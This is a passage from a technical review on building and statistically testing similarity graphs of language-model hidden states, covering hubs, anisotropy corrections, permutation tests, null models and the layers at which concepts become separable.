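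The numbers conflict. Another table gives 7.5% instead of 92.4% for the same layer and threshold. That table covers anchors at least 200 tokens apart. Distance in the text can't explain the gap, though, because a third table gives 88.6% for anchors at least 250 tokens apart. The figures 92.4% and 3.42 steps also reappear in a table about a different dataset. At least one of these results must be an error or come from a setting that Sayeedi doesn't describe.

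As the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.75 in steps of 0.02, the share of connected anchors at layer 24 rises from 0% to 2.0%, 7.5%, 15.5%, 30.0% and 48.5%, with no sudden jump at 0.81. One would expect a smooth increase like this as a threshold moves down through a range of similarities. Connectivity may well rise with depth in this model, but the size and cause of the rise are unclear.

Sayeedi also used the graphs to detect hallucinations, answers that the source text doesn't support. Some prompts contained a passage with the answer, and others contained only similar-looking passages without it. Sayeedi looked for a path from an entity in the passage to the corresponding entity in the response. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a path connected 92.4% of these pairs when the passage contained the answer and 14.8% when it didn't. A classifier based on connectivity and path length reached an AUROC of 0.89,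 compared with 0.74 for perplexity (a measure of how improbable the response is under the model's own predictions) and 0.68 for word overlap between response and passage.

This result is harder to attribute to an offset, because the layer and threshold were the same for both kinds of prompt. But it depends heavily on the threshold. The AUROC was about 0.55, close to chance, at thresholds below 0.60. It peaked between 0.78 and 0.83 and fell rapidly above 0.85. A threshold that suits one model may not suit another, because 0.81 connected 42.0% of the distant anchors in Phi-3-Mini and 7.5% in Qwen.

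Word repetition could also be a simpler explanation. When a passage contains the answer, the response will often repeat a word from it, and two occurrences of the same word tend to have similar hidden states. Word overlap across the whole response is too coarse a baseline to rule this out. A better baseline would check only whether the answer entity appears in the passage.

### Hubs

A k-nearest-neighbour graph avoids the problem of a fixed threshold, but it can contain hubs. To identify them, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, count how many items have a given item among their k nearest neighbours. When all the items come from one set, this count averages k. An item with a much higher count is a hub. Their experiments used k = 10 and a hub cutoff of 100.

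Hubs can arise from the geometry of high-dimensional space alone. If points come from a standard normal distribution in 300 dimensions, most pairs are about 25 apart and hardly any are closer than 20. When distances are so similar, a point slightly closer to the centre of the cloud than the others can become the nearest neighbour of a great many of them, even though it isn't especially close to any. Nielsen and colleagues call such a point a nuisance hub.

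If a nuisance hub is among the neighbours of 100 words, the usual rule for undirected graphs puts all 100 words within two steps of one another. This shortens paths and may merge separate groups. If the hub is an animal name, it also adds an animal to 100 neighbourhoods, which raises label overlap for animals and lowers it for tools. A mutual graph limits these effects because no item can have more than k edges, though some items may have none.

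Other hubs reflect something the model does. To predict the next token, a language model compares its final hidden state with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues treated the ten most probable tokens as the "neighbours" of a text, and proved that distances defined by these probabilities don't concentrate unless the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability. They still found large hubs. In each of five models, with 50,000 short texts from each of three sources, at least one token was a neighbour of more than 10,000 texts.

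These hubs were mostly common tokens such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks, and they varied with the kind of text. For Pythia's predictions on one collection, how often a hub appeared as a neighbour had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in that collection, but 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. Pythia was also right more often when its top prediction was a hub (39%) than when it wasn't (28%). Removing these hubs would discard real information about the model's predictions.

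But most similarity graphs compare hidden states with other hidden states. Nielsen and colleagues did find nuisance hubs in those comparisons, and in comparisons between vocabulary vectors, and they recommend correcting for them. The cause isn't fully understood, because hubs appeared even in some cases where distances didn't concentrate.

### What each correction removes

**Centring** subtracts the average vector from every item. In the two-vector example, it removes (0, 10) and restores the cosine of −1. It also reduces one cause of hubs, since after centring every item has the same average dot product with the whole set. But the average depends on which items are in the graph. If they are all animals, centring removes whatever animals have in common. Adding vehicles changes the average, and therefore the similarity of every pair of animals.

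Centring can even determine the result. In *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, Krishna Kumar (2025) subtracted each image's average from its patch tokens and found that similarity stayed near zero through many layers, which became the "plateau" in a three-phase account of how vision transformers work. But centred vectors sum to zero, so if n of them have equal lengths, their average cosine must be −1/(n − 1), or about −0.005 for the 196 patches of a standard image. The first ten blocks of the largest model all scored −0.004 or −0.003. Centred similarity also can't show that all the tokens are becoming more alike. In the mid-sized model, it fell from 0.011 to 0.005 over the last three blocks, while raw similarity rose from 0.254 to 0.686.

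A massive activation can also distort the average. Suppose the first token in a 200-token passage has a value of 2,000 in one coordinate. The other tokens have 0 in that coordinate, and their vectors have length 10 and point in unrelated directions, so the cosines between them are about 0. The average in that coordinate is 10, so centring gives each of the other tokens a value of −10 there and raises the cosines between them to about 0.5. Excluding the first token before computing the average prevents this.

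**Removing dominant directions** reduces the influence of coordinates that still vary widely after centring. Parupudi tested how well cosine matched the similarity labels in seven datasets. In the nine models where one coordinate accounted for over 1% of the variance, removing the ten directions of greatest variance raised the average rank correlation from 0.324 to 0.417. It also eliminated 87% of the best alternative measures' advantage over cosine, compared with 10% for removing ten random directions. In the other ten models, removing the top ten directions lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those directions contained useful information.

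Whether the leading directions can be removed safely depends on the concept. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's language from the directions that hold 98% of the variance, and separately from the remaining directions. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, two directions held 98% of the variance but contained almost no information about language, while probes on the remaining directions were almost perfectly accurate. In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, the accuracy of probes on the leading directions never fell below 77%, so removing those directions would discard part of the concept under study.

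Standardising is a milder alternative. It keeps every coordinate but gives those that contain mostly noise as much weight as the rest.

**Rank-based measures** replace each number in a vector with its rank among that vector's coordinates, then correlate the ranks. A value of 2,000 counts only as the largest, however far it is above the next. On Parupudi's nine affected models, this improved the correlation with the labels by 0.053 over plain cosine, and on the other ten it made no difference. But ranking discards real differences in size. Ranks also depend on the coordinate axes, which have no special status in the residual stream, so rotating the space could change which items are neighbours. And if an offset spreads over many coordinates, all items will have similar rankings, so the baseline similarity stays high.

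**Matching edge density** means choosing a separate threshold for each layer so that every graph has the same number of edges. A passage of 250 tokens has 31,125 pairs, and keeping the most similar 2% gives 622 edges, so each token has about five on average. Under the simple offset model above, this yields the same graph however long the offset is. Applying this method to layers 4 and 24 of Qwen2.5-1.5B would test whether the tokens really regroup. But it can't show that all tokens are becoming more similar, and it creates edges even when no items are meaningfully related. Using a fixed k has the same two limitations.

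Strong anisotropy often does little harm to neighbour rankings. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, averaged RoBERTa's token vectors to represent sentences and found a mean cosine of 0.984 across sentence pairs. Yet the cosines still had a rank correlation of 0.650 with human ratings of similarity. Holmström and colleagues tested the effect on neighbours more directly by centring the vectors. They used a score from 0 to 1 for how much different languages mix among each token's five nearest neighbours. Centring changed each model's peak score by at most 0.010. With averaged sentence vectors, it changed the score by up to 0.127, so this check matters more for neighbour graphs built from such vectors.

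A threshold can also be set relative to the baseline, which allows the number of edges to vary. When comparing neighbouring layers, Patrawala and colleagues treated a cosine below −0.1 as a sign that one layer was opposing another. They justified this cutoff by comparing contributions from different tokens, whose cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cutoff was about three standard deviations below the mean. A similarity graph could set its cutoff the same way at each depth, but above the baseline.

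None of these corrections removes a confound that differs between the groups being compared, such as text length. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) averaged hidden states over whole programs. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming language's apparent closeness to English correlated with the average length of its programs (absolute rank correlation up to 0.96). They therefore centred the vectors and restricted the comparison to programs of 200 to 800 characters.

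### Limits of two-dimensional pictures

Researchers often illustrate clusters with PCA (principal component analysis), which projects vectors onto the directions of greatest variance. If a rogue coordinate is large for full stops and small for other tokens, the plot may show two clumps that reflect punctuation. Plotting software can also stretch both axes to fill the frame, which makes a direction with 3% of the variance look as important as one with 90%. PCA plots of attention and MLP outputs can mislead in the same ways.

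PCA can also hide groups. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a plot of the first two principal components would show the languages thoroughly mixed, even though a probe can separate them almost perfectly using the other components.

UMAP, another popular method, starts from a k-nearest-neighbour graph and arranges the points in a plane by pulling neighbours together and pushing other points apart, which tends to widen gaps between groups. It also rescales distances around each point to suit the local spacing, so a sparse group and a dense one can look equally compact. With a small k, it can break an evenly spread cloud into islands. Any hubs or distortions in the neighbour graph carry over to the picture. The size of an island and the distance between two islands are therefore poor evidence of separation. Label overlap or density-peak clustering in the original space is a better test of whether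 a group in the picture is real, provided the similarity measure has passed the checks above.

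## How much structure would appear by chance?

A similarity score means little without a baseline, even when the measure is well chosen, because two unrelated networks can score 0.8 out of 1 on one popular measure and 0.01 on another. To find the baseline, researchers use a null model, a randomised version of the data that lacks the structure they are looking for but keeps as much of everything else as possible.

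### Neighbours that unrelated networks share

Neighbourhood overlap has a simple baseline. Suppose two networks each have a vector for the same n items, and their arrangements have nothing to do with each other. An item's k nearest neighbours in the second network are then a random choice from the other n − 1 items. Each of its neighbours in the first network has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being among them, so the expected overlap is

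k / (n − 1)

If two similarity graphs of the same n items are unrelated, the expected fraction of an item's k nearest neighbours that appear in both graphs is k/(n − 1). With 1,000 items and k = 10, this is 10/999, or about 0.01, and only about one item in ten has even a single neighbour in common between the two graphs. The formula doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so wide and narrow networks have the same baseline.

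A score above the baseline shows that the two arrangements are related, but the relation may be trivial. If a single item, called a hub, is among every other item's ten nearest neighbours in both networks, it alone adds about 0.1 to the overlap, which is ten times the chance level.

### The width effect

CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares two whole arrangements at once. For each network, one subtracts the average vector and then tabulates the dot product of every item with every item, including itself. In its usual linear form, CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

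CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the vectors for items i and j in the first network, Lᵢⱼ is the corresponding dot product in the second, and each sum is over all i and j. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change if you rotate a network's vectors or multiply them all by the same nonzero number.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of unrelated vectors is above 0 and grows with d/n, the number of coordinates divided by the number of items. This happens because the diagonal of each table holds each item's dot product with itself, which is a sum of d squares and so grows in proportion to d. In the dot product of two unrelated items, positive and negative terms largely cancel, so its typical size grows only as √d. The diagonal therefore dominates in a wide network, and any two tables with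 a dominant diagonal look alike.

For n items and d independent, normally distributed coordinates of equal variance, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that gives 0.43 for networks with 768 coordinates and 0.80 for networks with 4,096. Large models could therefore appear to agree with each other more than small ones do, even if every vector were random. The baseline is lower if a few coordinates hold most of the variance, as they do in some language models, so estimating it from the data is safer than relying on a formula.

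Width also inflates the score of related networks. Gröger and colleagues consider two networks that share half of their variance. Their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited items, but with a fixed number of items it approaches 1 as the networks get wider.

### The depth effect

Researchers usually don't know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all pairs of layers and report the best score. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs. The more pairs researchers compare, the higher the best score will be by chance. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 768 pairs amount to fewer than 768 independent comparisons, but deeper networks still provide more independent comparisons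 than shallower ones.

Gröger and colleagues showed that picking the highest CKA from many pairs of layers inflates the result. They used artificial networks with independent random numbers at every layer, and the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Correcting each pair's score separately before picking the highest didn't remove the inflation.

### The permutation test

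Their remedy for both effects is a permutation test, which works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score with the items correctly paired, so that each sentence's vector in one network goes with the same sentence's vector in the other.
2. Shuffle the second network's vectors among the items. Sentence 1 in the first network might now go with sentence 738 in the second. Each cloud of vectors keeps its width, anisotropy and hubs, and only the pairing changes.
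3. Compute the score again, and repeat the shuffle K times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of such scores) / (K + 1)

If 3 of 200 shuffles score at least as high as the real pairing, p is (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.02. The added 1 counts the real pairing, which would be just another arrangement if the networks were unrelated. With 200 shuffles, p therefore can't be lower than 1/201.

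A p-value indicates how surprising the score would be without a relationship, but not how strong the relationship is. For that, Gröger and colleagues rescale the score. They sort the real and shuffled scores together and take a threshold τ near the top, which for 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level is the 191st of the 201 values. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

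where s is the real score. A CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.21. A neighbourhood overlap of 0.20 with a threshold of 0.012 becomes 0.19, although the raw scores looked very different.

If the reported score is the best from many layer pairs, the test has to repeat that selection. Each shuffle must apply the same new order to all layers of the second network, and the test then compares the reported score with the best score from each shuffle.

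### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues used the test to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of models, each with one language model and one vision model, on 1,024 image-text pairs.

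Before calibration, agreement rose with the language model's capability on every measure. For linear CKA, calibration reduced the correlation between score and capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA with a built-in correction for small samples, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For neighbourhood overlap with k = 10, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. More capable models therefore agree more on which items are near which, but there is little evidence that they agree more on the overall geometry. Some global agreement remains, since all 204 pairs still scored higher on CKA than their shuffled versions.

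Gröger and colleagues also report that an item's neighbours match across models, but the distances to them do not. They tested this using a version of CKA that replaces dot products with a similarity measure that falls quickly with distance. At the narrowest setting, raw scores were close to 1, but after calibration they were about 0, and most pairs of models were no better than chance. This result is hard to interpret because, at that setting, different items have almost no similarity in either network, so the tables contain little except each item's similarity to itself. The test might not detect agreement on distances even if it existed.

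*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) offers a reinterpretation based on two differences between neighbourhood overlap and CKA. Neighbourhood overlap is local and considers only which items are related, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. To separate these differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, namely the share of edges that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. By chance, this share would be 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 items. All 204 pairs of models exceeded chance, and agreement generally rose with capability, as it did for neighbourhood overlap. The paper concludes that whether a measure uses relations or distances matters more than whether it is local or global.

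The global measure is more local than it appears, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the edge from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these edges make up more than half of the tree. This may partly explain why the tree scores and the neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. Comparing only the remaining edges would test global agreement better.

Their evidence on distances is more informative than the narrow version of CKA. They kept the shared neighbours and shared tree edges fixed, put the lengths from both networks on a common scale, and gave each neighbour or edge less weight the more its length differed between the two. At a tolerance where a 10% difference cuts the weight to about 0.39, the scores kept 39% of their value for neighbours and 35% for tree edges. At a tolerance ten times stricter, they kept less than 6%. A stricter tolerance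 must lower the scores, but the rise in scores with capability also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. The models seem to agree on distances to within roughly 10%. This may not mean much, because distances in high-dimensional spaces vary little.

Both papers compare different models with each other. For two layers of the same model, random pairing is far too weak a baseline, because the later layer's hidden state contains much of the earlier layer's.

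### Matching the null model to the question

*A Path Already Walked*, a position paper on applying methods from network neuroscience to transformers, argues that any claim about a transformer's graph should specify the nodes, edges, prompts and null model. Otherwise, the result may mainly reflect preprocessing choices. The right null model depends on the claim:

| Question | Null model | What stays the same | What changes |
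|---|---|---|---|
| Do neighbours share a concept? | Shuffled labels | The graph and the size of each concept | Which items have which label |
| Does the graph have communities? | Degree-preserving rewiring | Each node's number of edges | Which nodes the edges join |
| Did training create the structure? | Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | The weights |
| Does a sublayer's output suit its own token? | Outputs swapped between tokens | The outputs as a set | Which token receives which output |

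**Shuffled labels** give the label overlap expected if the concept were unrelated to the graph. With two equally common labels it is about 0.5, and for a concept with 10 members among 1,000 items, those members would average about 0.009. But when items come in groups, such as occurrences of the same word, the labels have to be shuffled between whole groups. Suppose the items are 20 words, 10 animals and 10 tools, in 50 sentences each, and each item's ten nearest neighbours are other occurrences of the same word. Label overlap is then 1. Shuffling the labels of individual occurrences lowers it to about 0.5, which makes the result look highly significant. But any division of the 20 words into two groups, however arbitrary, would also score 1. Shuffling labels between whole words therefore gives the real score every time, so p is 1.

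Even a correct shuffling test can be too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies small networks that learn to solve physics equations, and looks for physical concepts in their activations. Any quantity that varies smoothly over space and time passes a shuffling test, because shuffling destroys the smoothness. All the concepts passed easily, so the study required a score above the 95th percentile of scores from a set of comparison networks, some untrained and others trained on different equations.

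An untrained network shows how much structure comes from the architecture and the inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which standard statistics found brain activity in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The equivalent for a language model is finding concepts in a network with random weights. The paper compared probes on the language model BERT with probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer. For part of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it comes from the word itself and survives a pass through random layers.

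Randomising only part of a model tests what training added to that part. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the same paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised the blocks. A probe explained 45% of the variance in places' latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and 38% after the random blocks. The trained model's last layers did significantly better, so its blocks had added something. Randomising a single block would test that block's contribution in the same way. These tests could use label overlap instead of probe accuracy. Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

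**Swapping outputs between tokens** applies the shuffling idea to one sublayer. Suppose adding an MLP layer's outputs to the residual stream raises label overlap from 0.60 to 0.70. A researcher can add each token's output to a different token's hidden state and recompute the overlap. The swapped outputs have the same lengths and shared offset as the real ones. If they also raised the overlap to 0.70, the increase wouldn't depend on what the layer computed for each token.

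The overlap with the layer's real outputs must be higher than both the overlap with swapped outputs and the overlap before the layer. A layer that only lengthened each hidden state by 10% would leave all cosine similarities unchanged, but swapping its outputs would add noise and lower the overlap. A useful further test is to swap outputs only between tokens with the same label. If the overlap still rises, the layer may be adding much the same vector to every member of a concept.

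### Why random graphs have communities

An algorithm that maximises modularity searches for the best way to divide a graph. There are more than 10¹⁶⁵ ways to divide 200 nodes into seven groups, and some of them will fit accidental clumps of edges very well. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral did the calculation for random graphs of 200 nodes, where each pair has an edge with probability 0.02. A typical division into seven equal groups has about 8 edges inside each group, but the best has about 36. The best division has a modularity of about 0.49, almost as high as the 0.5 for the two unconnected triangles of animals and tools in the six-word example.

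The fair comparison for a division found by an algorithm is therefore what the same algorithm finds on random graphs. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) shows that random divisions of a graph have an average modularity below zero, so almost any optimised division would look impressive beside them. The paper also shows that the highest modularity of a random graph falls in proportion to one over the square root of the average degree. If a threshold graph has four times as many edges at one layer as at another, its chance modularity there is roughly half as high, so a drop in modularity between the two layers may have nothing to do with concepts.

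Chance modularity also depends on node degrees. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* finds that it is proportional to the average square root of the degree divided by the average degree. For the same average degree, uneven degrees make this ratio smaller, so a plain random graph is the wrong baseline for a graph with hubs. Degree-preserving rewiring solves this problem by repeatedly picking two edges, say a–b and c–d, and replacing them with a–d and c–b, which leaves every node with as many edges as before. *Mining the modular structure of protein interaction networks* (2014) used both kinds of random graph as baselines for networks of interacting proteins.

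For similarity graphs, even rewiring is too weak a baseline. If dog is close to both cat and horse, cat and horse are probably fairly close to each other, so similarity graphs contain many triangles whether or not the items form groups. Rewiring destroys most of these triangles. *Consistency of modularity clustering on random geometric graphs* (2016) proves that when edges join nearby random points, the highest modularity approaches 1 as the number of points grows. The simplest case is a ring of evenly spaced points, each joined to its two neighbors. The ring has no groups, but by the formula of Guimerà and colleagues its highest modularity is about 1 − 2/√n, which is 0.80 for 100 points and 0.98 for 10,000.

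Separate pieces of a graph can also arise by chance. According to *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components, and Applications in Data Science* (2017), joining each of n random points in a square to its two nearest neighbours produces about 0.049n pieces, or about 49 for 1,000 points.

A stricter test would compare the hidden states with random vectors drawn from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, using the same graph construction and algorithm for both. Communities that score higher in the hidden states than in the random vectors are better evidence of real groups, because the random vectors have the same dominant directions but no separate clusters.

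The algorithm can also miss real groups. McDiarmid and Skerman explain that the best division never splits a connected component with fewer than √(2m) edges, where m is the number of edges in the whole graph. In a graph with 5,000 edges, this limit is 100. Two groups of ten items, each with all 45 possible internal edges and joined by a single edge, have 91 edges. If they have no edges to the rest of the graph, the best division puts them in one community, although it would separate them if the edge between them were removed.

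### Confirming a chosen layer

A common way to locate a concept is to compute its label overlap at every layer and pick the highest. The more layers a model has, the more likely it is that at least one will show high overlap by chance. If the concept is unrelated to the graph and the model has 32 independent layers, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Similarity between adjacent layers lowers this figure but doesn't bring it down to 5%.

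The best layer's score is misleading even if the concept is present. Suppose the true label overlap is 0.60 at all 32 layers and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured score will average about 0.64, and chance will determine which layer gets it. A researcher could easily describe that layer as the one where the concept becomes clearest, but its expected score on new items is still 0.60.

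A permutation test that takes the best layer in every shuffle can show that the concept is present at some layer, but it doesn't correct the inflated score or confirm the choice of layer. Doing so requires one set of items to choose the layer and another to measure the score there. The second set should contain new words, since new sentences with the same words could repeat the same chance patterns. A claim that the concept peaks at layer 20 also requires measuring the other layers on the new items.

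The same applies to every other setting a researcher adjusts after seeing the results. Trying six values of k and three corrections for anisotropy at each of 32 layers gives 576 scores to choose from. *A Path Already Walked* recommends reporting how results change with the threshold and keeping discovery separate from validation.

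## At which layers do concepts become separable?

Researchers have found concepts to be most separable as early as the third layer of a language model and as late as the 32nd of 36. Some of this variation reflects real differences between concepts, but much of the rest comes from the choice of token, prompt and criterion, which can reverse a trend even within one model.

### Word classes at masked and visible positions

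*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) brought a measure called manifold capacity from neuroscience to transformers. A manifold, in this usage, is the cloud of vectors that belong to one class, such as all occurrences of one word. Suppose a layer has N coordinates and someone sorts P of these clouds into two groups at random. If P is small, a flat boundary can almost always separate the groups, and if P is large, it almost never can. Manifold capacity is the ratio

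α = P / N

at the value of P where half of all random groupings are separable.

The study used 50 vectors per class. If the vectors did not group by class, capacity would be about 2/50, or 0.04. If every class shrank to a single point, it would be about 2. In BERT, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates, these limits correspond to about 31 and 1,536 classes. Capacity rises when the classes' clouds of vectors get smaller, spread along fewer dimensions or have less correlated centres.

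BERT reads text in both directions and learned by filling in words hidden behind a mask token. The study compared its hidden states at masked positions, which were labelled with the missing word, to those at positions where the word was visible. At masked positions, capacity rose with depth for individual words, parts of speech, named entities and a set of semantic tags, but at visible positions it fell, most steeply for individual words.

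The difference follows from where the vectors start. Every masked position receives the same mask token, so its vector has almost no information about the missing word until attention brings in context. By the last layer, the vector must contain enough information for BERT to distinguish the candidate words. At visible positions, the 50 occurrences of a word share an embedding and start at nearly the same point, so separation can hardly improve. Every layer then mixes in context that differs from sentence to sentence.

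Ambiguous words were an exception. Among visible words that can serve as at least three parts of speech, capacity for part of speech rose with depth, and it rose most in the middle layers. The embedding of such a word can't determine its part of speech, so context provides useful information. Parts of speech with few members, such as determiners, became harder to separate, as individual words did.

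The study also trained linear classifiers to recognise part of speech at visible positions, and the trend in accuracy depended on the amount of training data. Accuracy rose with depth when 80% of the data was used for training, as in earlier work with probes, but fell when 10% was used. The study's explanation is that the classes become more tangled overall, while the occurrences of each single word become better separated by part of speech. A probe with enough examples can learn these word-by-word distinctions, but capacity mostly reflects how tangled the classes are overall.

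The decline at visible positions also appeared in the first GPT, which processes text only from left to right. But after further training on part-of-speech tagging, BERT's capacity for part of speech rose with depth at visible positions too.

### Exam subjects and answers

Doimo and colleagues did the most detailed study of clusters in newer language models. They ran exam questions on 57 subjects through six models and applied density-peak clustering to the hidden states of the final token, where the model has to produce its answer. They then compared the clusters with the subjects and the answer letters.

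Without worked examples in the prompt, the adjusted Rand index between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27 in Llama 3 8B. With five examples, it peaked at 0.82 near layer 3 of 32. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject. Related subjects had neighbouring clusters, with mathematics near physics and chemistry, and medicine near biology. The index peaked at 0.72 in Llama 3 70B and 0.63 in Mistral 7B, although the paper's appendix gives 0.65 and 0.53 for the layers where agreement is highest.

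More examples made the peak earlier and narrower. Without examples, the index in Llama 3 8B had a broad plateau that lasted until layer 13. With one or two, there were a couple of peaks between layers 3 and 9, and with five there was a single peak.

This organisation breaks down around the middle of the network. In Llama 3 8B with examples, the number of clusters falls from between 60 and 70 to between 10 and 20, and answer letters start to affect how questions cluster more than subjects do. The change is clearest in models that Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on questions of this kind. Between layers 20 and 30 of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, four or five large clusters held more than 70% of the questions, and one answer letter dominated each cluster.

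The index between those clusters and the answers was only about 0.25, which looks weak. The main text appears to use the correct letters as labels, though an appendix caption refers to the letters the model predicted. If the labels are the correct letters, the model's mistakes limit the score. Suppose the clusters match the model's own answers perfectly, the four letters are equally common, and the errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. At accuracy a, the index is then

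ARI = ((4a − 1) / 3)²

With 65% accuracy, this gives 0.28. For the fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, with about 78.5% accuracy, it gives 0.51, compared with a measured value of about 0.45. So the fine-tuned models' clusters may follow their own answers closely.

With five examples instead of fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B was just as accurate (65.1% against 64.8%), yet its index for answers stayed below 0.05, and one cluster held 70% of the questions in the last layers. Doimo and colleagues point out that a hidden state can be on the correct side of a boundary but still close to it. When a model's predictions are uncertain, many states lie near the boundary and fill the gap that density-peak clustering uses to separate clusters. Llama 3 70B did form answer clusters with examples alone, with an index between 0.35 and 0.40. Without examples, its index fell from 0.3 to 0.05 in the second half of the network.

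### Did the examples create the subject clusters?

The worked examples came from the same subject as the question, and the dataset supplies exactly five per subject. Every five-example astronomy prompt therefore contains the same worked questions, perhaps in a different order, and only the final question is new. If all questions were the same length, any two astronomy prompts would share five-sixths of their text. The clusters at layer 3 could reflect this shared text, even if the activations there don't represent what the final question is about.

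Doimo and colleagues conclude that a longer, relevant prompt lets models identify the subject earlier and more accurately. But shared text would also raise the index as examples are added, and the index would peak early if the clusters needed little processing. Shared text could also explain the sensible arrangement of the clusters, because worked examples in chemistry and physics share vocabulary.

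The 2024 paper doesn't control for this. It varies the model, the number of examples, the clustering threshold and the dataset, but never pairs a question with examples from a different subject. A second collection of about 6,700 questions also gave an index above 0.8, which shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't identify its cause.

In the paper's own results, some subject structure exists even without shared examples, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. Without them, the index was around 0.25 in the two Llama 3 models, which were the most accurate at the task or close to it, and below 0.18 in the less accurate models.

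Doimo and colleagues report 60 to 70 clusters in the early layers of Llama 3 8B when the prompt contains examples, which is close to the number of subjects, 57. If prompts with one example were grouped by identical example text, there could be up to 285 clusters, because each subject has five examples to draw from. The clusters therefore probably don't track the examples' exact wording, but they could still track their vocabulary and format.

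A direct test would pair each question with five examples from a different, randomly chosen subject. If the clusters followed the examples, we could learn little about the final question from the early peak, but the objection would fail if they followed the question. Another test would give every question the same mixed set of examples, so that the shared text couldn't distinguish the subjects.

### Separable before aligned with the output

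Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, used tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They chose the eight examples in each prompt at random, so the choice of examples gave no clue to the correct answer. They measured separability as the accuracy of a linear classifier on final-token states it hadn't been trained on.

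In Llama 2 70B, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Adding examples made the model's answers more accurate but had little effect on separability. The accuracy gain came from alignment, which describes whether the classes differ in a direction that affects the output.

To choose between "positive" and "negative", a model compares the final hidden state h with an output vector for each word. The choice between the two depends only on

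(E_positive − E_negative) · h

where E_positive and E_negative are the output vectors. Suppose positive reviews are at (1, 0), negative reviews at (−1, 0), and the difference between the output vectors is (0, 1). A probe can separate the reviews perfectly, but the expression is 0 for both groups, so the model has no basis for a choice. Yang and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy can't exceed the best linear separability of its final hidden states. It reaches that limit if the best separating direction coincides with the difference between the output vectors and no other word outscores the two labels.

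Measures of alignment stayed low in the early layers and rose sharply once separability had levelled off. The two stages appeared with 4 to 24 examples, and also when the labels in the examples were uninformative, although alignment and accuracy were then lower.

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, replicated the order of the two stages in Llama 3 8B. They also ran an experiment that shows what similarity graphs can miss. For a sentiment task, they calculated the average change that worked examples make to the hidden state, then added this same vector to the state of each review without examples. The best combination of layers and strength reached about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for prompts with examples.

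Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them, so a k-nearest-neighbour graph built from those distances would be identical before and after the addition, even though the addition changed which words the model was most likely to output. The graph can show at which layer two classes separate, but not at which layer the model becomes ready to output their names.

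These results are also relevant to the exam questions, where examples that revealed nothing about the label hardly affected separability, whereas examples from the question's own subject roughly tripled the index for subjects. Shared text would produce this pattern, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because a linear probe can find classes that density-peak clustering misses.

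### Syntax and meaning

A network also encodes a sentence's grammar and its meaning differently across its layers. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied both in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They collected about 2,000 pairs of "syntax twins", which have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To study meaning, they paired sentences with paraphrases that had a different structure.

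They then tested whether the two halves of the pairs had the same neighbours. If the traveler sentence is closest to some other sentence, the fox sentence should be close to that sentence's twin. The score is 1 if nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. Randomly paired sentences scored 0 at every layer.

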